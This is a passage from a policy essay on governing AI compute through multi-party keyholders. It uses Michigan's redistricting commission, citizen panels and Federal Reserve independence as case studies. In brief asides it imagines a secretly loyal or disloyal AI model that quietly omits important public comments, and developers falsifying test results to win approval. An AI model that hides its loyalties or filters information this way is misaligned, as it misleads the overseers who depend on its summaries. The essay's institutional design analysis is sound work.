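The rule also makes blocking easier. Three members of either party can block, as can four of the unaffiliated members, whereas blocking under a simple majority takes seven refusals.

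It worked as intended in December 2021. Ballotpedia News' *Michigan citizen redistricting commission approves new legislative maps* reports that the state Senate map passed by nine votes to four, with exactly two Democrats and two Republicans in favour. Losing one more vote from either party would have defeated it. According to SBAM, a small-business association, Douglas Clark, a Republican, said he had passed over his own plan because it had too little support and the public preferred the other one. The state House map passed by 11 votes to two.

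If no map satisfies the rule, each commissioner can submit one, and all 13 rank them. The map with the most points wins if at least two commissioners from outside its author's group ranked it in their top half. If no map passes that test, the secretary of state picks one at random.

This fallback prevents a small group from blocking maps forever, but it weakens the protection for each party. Two unaffiliated members could provide the outside support a Democrat's map needs, so it could win without any Republican's support. Members who expect to do well in the ranking also have a reason to refuse a compromise. Michigan needs a fallback because it can't hold elections without districts, but a compute scheme usually has the safer option of leaving the chips locked.

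Rules that give each group a say protect only the groups their designers name. Michigan groups its commissioners by political affiliation, so no region has a guaranteed say. Rhonda Lange, a Republican commissioner, complained during the commission's debate over the state Senate maps that northern Michigan "was given the short end of the stick", according to Interlochen Public Radio (2021). A compute panel balanced between two American parties would likewise give no vote to foreigners whom an American project might harm.

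### All three groups had the same lawyers

In December 2023, three federal judges unanimously held that the commission had violated the US Constitution by drawing 13 districts in and around Detroit mainly on the basis of race. Seven were state House districts and six were state Senate districts, as the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan later restated in *Agee v. Benson* (2024).

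Kethledge's (2023) main opinion in *Agee v. Benson* draws on about 10,000 pages of transcripts. The commissioners started with no experience drawing districts and no knowledge of election law. Their lawyers repeatedly told them to limit Black voters to about 35–45% of the voting-age population in each Detroit-area district, although almost 80% of the city's residents were Black. The lawyers said federal voting law required this, but the court found no support for that claim in the Supreme Court's decisions on the law.

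Lisa Handley, an expert on voting data, had analyzed whether candidates preferred by Black voters could win with those percentages, and the lawyers relied on her analysis. She used figures from general elections, but Democrats nearly always win those in Detroit, so the contest that matters is the Democratic primary. The commission's mapping software had the same flaw. It showed candidates preferred by Black voters winning in one draft district after another because it was measuring whether Democrats would win.

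Bybit's signers had also relied on a single misleading display, though nobody in Michigan appears to have meant to deceive anyone. Requiring support from each group did not help, because Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated members all used the same advice and software.

A former Justice Department lawyer had warned the commissioners in February 2021 to look at primary results. That September, their own voting-rights lawyer agreed that this data was important. A commissioner asked whether they would get it, but received no answer. Several commissioners and many Detroit residents objected to splitting up communities, but the lawyers replied that federal law came first.

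Judge Janet Neff agreed with the result but thought the main opinion too harsh. She noted that the experts were highly respected, that the pandemic had delayed census data by six months, and that the commissioners had worked hard and in good faith. She quoted commissioner Erin Wagner, who said they were "13 citizens that didn't know what we were doing" and so relied on the experts. Neff's defence is fair, but it makes the problem more worrying for a compute scheme, because conscientious members still approved what their advisers wanted.

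Choosing better advisers might have been hard. Voters Not Politicians and the MGGG Lab report that the commissioners struggled to judge what skills their general counsel needed. The commissioners were so worried about appearing partisan that they preferred an executive director with no experience in government. People who don't know a subject may find it easier to judge whether an adviser looks neutral than whether the adviser is right.

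### Did the maps improve?

The first results on partisan fairness were good. In 2022, Democrats won 50–52% of the vote for Congress and each house of the state legislature, and got 53.8%, 52.6% and 50.9% of the seats, the smallest possible majority in each case. These figures come from an evaluation by groups with an interest in the outcome, since Voters Not Politicians led the campaign for the commission and MGGG built its online portal. But *Michigan’s Independent Redistricting Commission*, from the think tank R Street, also judges that the commission was imperfect but generally open and produced a fair map.

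The results for Black representation were worse. Detroit sent no Black representative to Congress for the first time in nearly 70 years, and the number of Black state senators fell. The maps were only part of the reason. In one congressional primary, the winner got less than 30% of the vote while seven Black candidates split the rest.

The court let the commission correct its own mistakes. Three of the 13 members resigned before the work began, and the state drew their replacements by lot, so no politician could choose them. Ten members supported the new House map, according to *Lessons Learned from the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission (MICRC)* (Gelman and Ivacko, 2024). For the Senate map, the commission switched to ranking the options after five rounds of voting failed. The court approved the two maps in March and July 2024.

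Politicians still had other ways to influence the commission. Gelman and Ivacko, who interviewed commissioners and staff, report that the legislature provided too little money, often late, although the constitution guarantees funding. In January 2024, two Republican legislators proposed abolishing the commission through the Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024). Michigan's commission is harder to weaken because it is in the constitution. Utah voters created theirs by ordinary law, and the legislature soon reduced it to an advisory body.

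### Citizens who have deliberated about AI

Randomly chosen or representative groups have already met to discuss AI, though with much less power than Michigan's commissioners. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups online, questioned experts, and completed surveys before and after. Most supported letting chatbots remember past conversations, or seem human, as long as users knew, but Meta did not have to follow their views.

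The People's Panel on AI, held the same year, was much smaller. Eleven people chosen by lot in England attended events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and then wrote recommendations that no government had to act on. One was to create a global body for AI in which citizens would take part.

These exercises suggest that people without technical training can form sensible views about how AI should behave. They are weak evidence about keyholders, because nobody asked the participants to approve or block a particular system, and nobody had much reason to bribe or threaten them.

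### Could a citizen panel hold a compute key?

A panel with a narrow question to answer would not need to understand how a model works. Evaluators could establish the technical facts, and the citizens could decide whether the purpose justified the risk. But whoever writes the question gains power. Citizens might answer "Should the army have better AI?" differently from "Should the president's office be able to direct military AI without keeping records?" Other keyholders should therefore be able to add questions, even if that complicates the decision.

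Michigan's experience strongly supports hiring experts who will argue against each other. Some of the people Gelman and Ivacko interviewed suggested hiring several lawyers who could present differing opinions. For compute, each group on the panel could hire its own adviser, and one adviser could be assigned to argue against the run. In Michigan, an adviser assigned to argue the other side would probably have kept asking for the missing primary results. Opposing advisers would help less if they all depended on test results that the developer had falsified.

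The staff who prepare summaries need similar checks. Michigan's commission received more than 30,000 public comments, and Gelman and Ivacko recommend using AI to help sort them, with people checking its work. A compute panel should not use the developer's own AI for this, since a secretly disloyal model could leave out important comments.

Secret information is harder to handle. Michigan's constitution requires the commission to do all its business in public, but in October 2021 it met privately with its lawyers to discuss confidential memos. News organisations sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that the meeting was unconstitutional. BridgeDetroit's *Michigan Supreme Court orders release of redistricting panel’s secret work* reports that the court ordered the commission to release a recording and seven of the ten memos. On the recording, the voting-rights lawyer pressed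 for lower percentages of Black voters. The commission met in private again the next month, according to WKAR's *Redistricting commission meets in private once again* (2022).

A compute panel could not be as open as Michigan's commission, because some of its evidence would be trade secrets or military plans. The government could vet a pool of citizens in advance and clear them to see this material. But a government that can reject anyone on security grounds is close to choosing the panel. Michigan's party leaders can remove at most 20 of 200 candidates, ten per party. A similar limit on security rejections would restrain the government, though someone who really was a security risk might then stay in the pool.

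Named citizens would also be easy to threaten. Michigan's commissioners reported personal attacks over electoral maps, and the stakes for AI could be much higher. A scheme could keep a pool of 200 trained people and draw 13 only after a request arrives. If a plotter had bribed 20 of the 200, the chance of at least seven of them being drawn would be about 1 in 25,000. As with randomly chosen judges, a resubmitted request would have to go back to the same panel. The late draw gives much less protection against a host government, which could find the 13 members quickly or threaten the whole pool at once.

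Speed is probably the biggest practical problem. Michigan's first commission took more than 15 months from its first meeting to its final vote, and the League of Women Voters of Michigan's *"Lessons Learned" Statement to MICRC* (2022) says recruits underestimated the workload. A trained pool could decide faster, but it could not sensibly approve a new licence every few days. The panel could approve a run once, leave renewals to other keyholders, and keep the right to reconvene if evaluators raised an alarm, though it would then rely on them to notice trouble.

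Citizens would be better suited to rare decisions, especially changes to the signing rule or the list of keyholders. A citizen panel could refuse a change on its merits, whereas volunteers like those used for the root key could only check that it had the proper approval. The panel might still approve a bad change if voters admired the person concerned.

### Seats for civil society

Some designers might prefer to give a key to charities, unions, professional bodies or campaign groups, whose staff can study AI for years rather than the few months a citizen serves. But a randomly chosen panel can claim to resemble the public, whereas an organisation speaks for its members, its donors or a cause. A human rights group may do valuable work defending prisoners who never chose it, but that doesn't give it a right to sign on everyone's behalf.

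Voters Not Politicians shows how difficult it can be to claim to speak for the public. Its claim was stronger than most campaign groups' because most Michigan voters supported its proposal. Yet when a lawyer with ties to the group applied to be the commission's general counsel, some commissioners objected to those ties and to his donations to Democrats, and the commission chose someone else.

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives civil society votes on its board. The board has two groups of ten voting members, one mainly for donors and the other for countries that carry out programmes and for civil society. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, or seven of ten if everyone votes. Civil society has three seats in the second group, so its members can block a decision with one ally from that group. The organisations choose their own representatives,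 which keeps governments from picking friendly ones but favours groups with the time and money to organise.

Funding is an easy route to capture. If one foundation funds three groups that hold keys, a designer should count them as one holder when assessing that foundation's influence, even if they work on different subjects. A developer could also fund a new group that looked independent. Designers could limit how much of a keyholder's income comes from one source and require keyholders to publish their donors. A host government could still withdraw a charity's legal status or freeze its bank account.

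Choosing by lot among eligible organisations would make the seats harder to buy, but someone would have to decide which organisations were eligible. Having civil-society groups argue before a citizen panel would usually be better than giving them keys. The groups could provide the persistent opposition that Michigan's commissioners lacked, and the panel could hear from groups that disagreed without deciding which of them represented the public.

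## Elected control or insulation, as tested at the Federal Reserve

Citizens drawn by lot and charities with board seats are not elected, which is a serious objection to giving either a veto over frontier AI. Decisions that could transform a country's economy or army arguably belong to people whom voters can remove. But if whoever wins office can replace the keyholders, a head of state who wants to use a compute run for a power grab can replace any who refuse to approve it. Insulating keyholders from elected politicians makes this harder, but also weakens their mandate.

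The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, has faced this problem for more than a century. It sets interest rates, and before an election politicians often want lower rates than the economy can sustain. In 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to try to dismiss one of its governors.

### How the Fed divides the power to appoint

The Fed's board has seven governors. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, for staggered terms of 14 years, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The 12 regional banks below the board belong to the commercial banks in their areas. At each regional bank, the directors who do not represent the commercial banks choose a president for a five-year term. The committee that sets interest rates has 12 voting members: the seven governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other 11 regional presidents in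 rotation. The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress can't withhold its funding.

A U.S. president who controls four governors, a majority of the board, could eventually control interest rates, which takes seven of those 12 votes. The board must approve each regional president, and can remove them if it gives its reasons in writing, so the four governors could gradually gain control of the regional presidents' five votes. A designer applying the blocking test should therefore count the regional presidents as separate holders only against someone who controls fewer than four governors.

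### How many governors a president can appoint

One governor's term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. If every governor serves a full term, a president fills two seats in four years. A president who hypothetically served eight years from January 2025 would fill a fourth seat only in 2032, a year before leaving.

Governors often leave early, though. On average, the number of seats a president fills in four years is

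number of seats × 4 ÷ average years served

| Average time a governor serves | Seats out of seven filled in four years |
|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 |
| 10 years | 2.8 |
| 7 years | 4 |
| 5 years | 5.6 |

Trump in his first term and Joe Biden each put four new governors on the board, twice as many as the schedule suggests and enough for a majority. A leader can also speed up departures by making the job unpleasant or offering a better one.

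A governor who replaces someone mid-term serves only the rest of that term. This keeps the terms staggered, but it can leave the newcomer dependent on the president. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, and needed a second nomination from Biden to get a full 14-year term.

A compute scheme could let each president fill only two seats per term and have someone else, such as the opposition's leader in the legislature, fill any further vacancies. Leaving those seats empty would be simpler and fairly safe, because no one could sign for them. But if five of seven holders had to sign, three vacancies would freeze the chips.

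### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

By August 2025 Trump was close to having appointed a majority of the Fed's board. He had appointed two of the sitting governors in his first term. Another governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned that month, and Trump gave her seat to his chief economic adviser, Stephen Miran, who at first took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning. Cook's seat would have given Trump a fourth appointee and a majority.

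On 20 August, the head of the federal housing agency published a letter accusing Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. He said she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. Cook denied the accusation. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), her lawyers pointed to reporting that four members of Trump's cabinet had filed similar mortgage applications.

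A federal judge blocked the dismissal on 9 September. The Supreme Court left that order in place while it considered the case, and on 29 June 2026 it ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) held that the president had to tell Cook what the evidence was and give her a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post did not meet that standard.

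Roberts also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's reasons. He left the exact meaning of "cause" open but said it must set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise, he wrote, "any perceived or alleged misstep (past or present) could provide a ready pretext" for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

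Cook kept her seat and her vote throughout the case, which is better protection than José Bustani had at the chemical weapons agency, where the tribunal ruled 15 months after he had lost his job. But the Supreme Court's ruling was only interim. The lower courts still had to examine the facts, and Trump could try again after giving her a proper hearing. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reports that he promised "appropriate action" the same day.

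The Fed's position is stronger than the close vote suggests. Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution lets presidents dismiss governors at will. The other three dissenters objected mainly that the majority had decided too much too soon. Even so, Cook's protection depended on judges whom the president did not control, and Poland's government showed that a determined political majority can end that kind of judicial independence.

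Rules about dismissal also don't prevent other kinds of pressure. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice to succeed Powell. WDIY reports that Powell has apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor so that Trump cannot fill his seat. A keyholder with less money or fewer allies might have resigned under the same pressure.

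### Most other agencies lose their protection

On the day it protected Cook, the Court ended similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five commissioners had seven-year terms, and by law the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

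In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. Roberts, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. He argued that voters then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A new agency that licensed companies' training runs would almost certainly do that. A designer should therefore assume that the president controls any key Congress gives to such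 an agency, whatever the law says about its members' terms.

Congress might try to extend the Fed's protection to control over AI compute by putting the Fed in charge of it. But in a footnote to the Cook ruling, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed extra regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The exception for the Fed depends on its resemblance to two national banks that Congress created in 1791 and 1816, and control over AI compute has no comparable precedent.

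Several justices doubt that the exception makes sense even for the Fed. Justice Elena Kagan called the Court's May 2025 order setting the Fed apart a "puzzle" because she thought the Fed's independence had the same legal basis as other agencies' independence (Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025)). Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings of June 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026)).

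The five-holder American scheme has another legal problem, because each party in Congress would choose a signer. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot appoint officials with significant power to carry out federal law. If the president had to appoint the minority's signer, he could probably dismiss that signer too. Federal judges would still be protected from dismissal because the Constitution gives them tenure. A key could also go to a group of state officials, whom no president can dismiss.

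Congress can also still decide how many members must agree before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance and supermajority votes, though it warns that these might leave an agency unable to act, a weakness that is useful in a compute lock. Suppose an agency has seven members, three from the opposition, and the chips need five signatures. If the president dismisses the three who object, only four remain, and the run stays blocked until the Senate confirms replacements. This works only if the president cannot appoint temporary members, and it would do little against a president whose party controls the Senate.

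### Does insulation change what officials do?

Economists have studied this question for decades, because inflation is easy to measure and central banks vary widely in their independence. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

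Independence may not have caused the difference. *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (Posen, 1993) argues that some countries have powerful groups, especially in finance, that oppose inflation, and that these groups support an independent central bank but would push for low inflation even without one. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) found that independence explained little after controlling for other differences, such as openness to trade.

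A central bank may also be less independent in practice than in law. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but that frequent changes of central bank governor did. In Turkey, for example, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation there passed 80% in 2022, far higher than in most countries during that year's worldwide surge.

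*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) gets closer to cause and effect, using records of presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair for lower rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, would eventually raise prices by about 8% without raising economic growth. The estimate depends heavily on one unusual president, but it is good evidence that pressure can change what officials do even if no official is fired.

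The most useful finding for compute may come from *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson, 2008), which found that making central banks more independent reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on their rulers. Rulers under weak limits could ignore the reform, and countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy. If compute keys follow the same pattern, insulation would help most in a country whose leader is tempted to break the rules but still worries about being caught.

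A central bank also gets many chances to recover from a mistake, since it sets rates several times a year and can see the results. Keyholders who approve one disastrous run may not get another chance, so even strong evidence from central banks would be only a rough guide.

### Tucker's conditions, applied to a compute key

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for giving power to unelected officials in *Unelected Power* (2018). Legislators should be able to state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about it should be reasonably settled. The officials should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. Tucker also requires a commitment problem, meaning that elected politicians would be tempted to abandon the goal when it became inconvenient.

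A compute key meets the commitment condition easily. A president who promised never to train a secretly loyal model would be most tempted to break the promise when he most wanted to stay in power, and a company would be tempted to skip safety tests if a rival were catching up.

The goal is harder to state for keyholders than for the Fed. Anyone can check whether inflation is near 2%, but nobody can measure whether keyholders have made a coup less likely. Years without one might mean that they did well or that nobody tried. Legislators could set a narrower goal, such as ensuring that no large training run starts unless independent evaluators have tested for hidden loyalties and several people have reviewed its code.

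Public preferences are settled on only some points. Very few people want a chief executive or a general to seize the government. The polling Wiblin cites suggests most Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety rules. But a keyholder can't tell from this how much delay they would accept, or whether to approve an AI system for the army or one that might put millions of people out of work.

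Those questions also involve the kind of choice that Tucker would keep away from unelected officials. The Fed makes some such choices, because higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, but its mandate limits them. A keyholder with a general power to decide which AI systems are good for the country would have no such limit and would fail Tucker's test badly. A keyholder who decided only whether a request met conditions written in law could probably pass.

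### Why should voters accept the limit?

Critics of insulation argue that it often hides politics instead of removing it. In the Slaughter ruling, Roberts quoted an article Kagan wrote before she became a judge, arguing that shielding an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the hope that neutral experts would run such agencies "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. In his dissent in Cook's case, Thomas traced the Fed's board to Woodrow Wilson, who complained that Americans did "too much by vote".

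Insulation can also benefit industry. Commercial banks own the Fed's regional banks and help choose their directors. If data-centre owners had a similar role in choosing compute keyholders, insulating the keyholders from the president might mainly increase the owners' influence.

Defenders reply that democracies already restrict what majorities can do. A government with 60% of the vote still can't jail its critics for their opinions or cancel the next election. Majorities sometimes choose these limits because they don't trust themselves. In his opinion in Cook's case, Roberts describes how Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and then gave the job of keeping the currency sound to a bank run by private directors.

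The reply is strongest when the keyholders' job is to keep elections meaningful. Winning an election gives a president the right to govern until the next one, and that right can't justify preventing it. The reply is much weaker when keyholders decide how fast a country should adopt AI, since voters could reasonably change their minds about that every few years.

How a country adopts the limit also matters. Adopting a constitution usually takes wider agreement than passing an ordinary law, and an insulated panel created by a bare majority could be one party's attempt to keep power after losing office. A panel approved by both parties would be better justified in stopping either of them.

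### Letting elected bodies write the rule

In Britain, the government has chosen the inflation target since 1997, and a committee at the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. The committee publishes its votes and minutes, and the Bank's governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders about interest rates, but the orders lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them.

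A compute scheme could divide the work in a similar way:

1. The legislature decides which runs need a licence, which tests they must pass and which purposes are forbidden.
2. A panel of seven with long, staggered terms applies those rules to each request. Five must sign, and the panel publishes its reasons, leaving out trade secrets.
3. A court can cancel a decision that breaks the rules, but cannot issue a licence itself.
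4. The legislature can overrule a refusal, but the chips accept its decision only 90 days after it becomes public.

The table compares this with simpler designs.

| Design | Who can start a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leaders hold the keys | A president whose party controls the legislature | Little protection against an executive coup |
| An insulated panel writes and applies the rules | Any five of its seven members | Voters can't correct a bad policy |
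| The legislature writes the rules and the panel applies them | Five members, or the legislature after 90 days | A patient majority gets its way |
| The president and the panel must both sign | The president with five members | Either can freeze frontier AI |

The third design seems best for most countries. The panel answers a question narrow enough to pass Tucker's test, and voters can change the policy by electing a different legislature. A president with a loyal majority could still force a run through, but he would have to do it openly, and his opponents would have three months to go to court, organise protests or persuade a few legislators to change their votes.

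The delay also needs protection, because one ordinary law can usually repeal another, and a majority could abolish the 90 days and approve the run on the same day. If the chips enforced the delay, repealing the law would not be enough to start the run early. Changing the delay could require two votes with a general election between them, which is how Sweden usually amends its constitution. A government that had already rigged the election would get past this rule, but one still planning to rig it would have to face voters first.

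In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to approve a run that the president opposed. This limits abuse by the legislature, but it doesn't restrain a president who wants the run and has a majority in Congress.

Stopping a run should be quicker than starting one, because a delayed run can usually resume but a stolen or misused model may be impossible to recall. The legislature could be allowed to suspend an approved run at once, for perhaps two weeks, while the panel reviewed it again. A president given the same power could act even faster, but could also use repeated suspensions to punish a company for refusing an unrelated demand.

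A war or other real emergency might require action in less than 90 days. Britain's arrangement for interest rates lets the Treasury act first and get Parliament's approval within 28 days. That would be dangerous for compute, because a president might need the chips for less time than that. An emergency licence could instead require the signatures of the president, the opposition's leader in the legislature and at least three panel members before the run starts.
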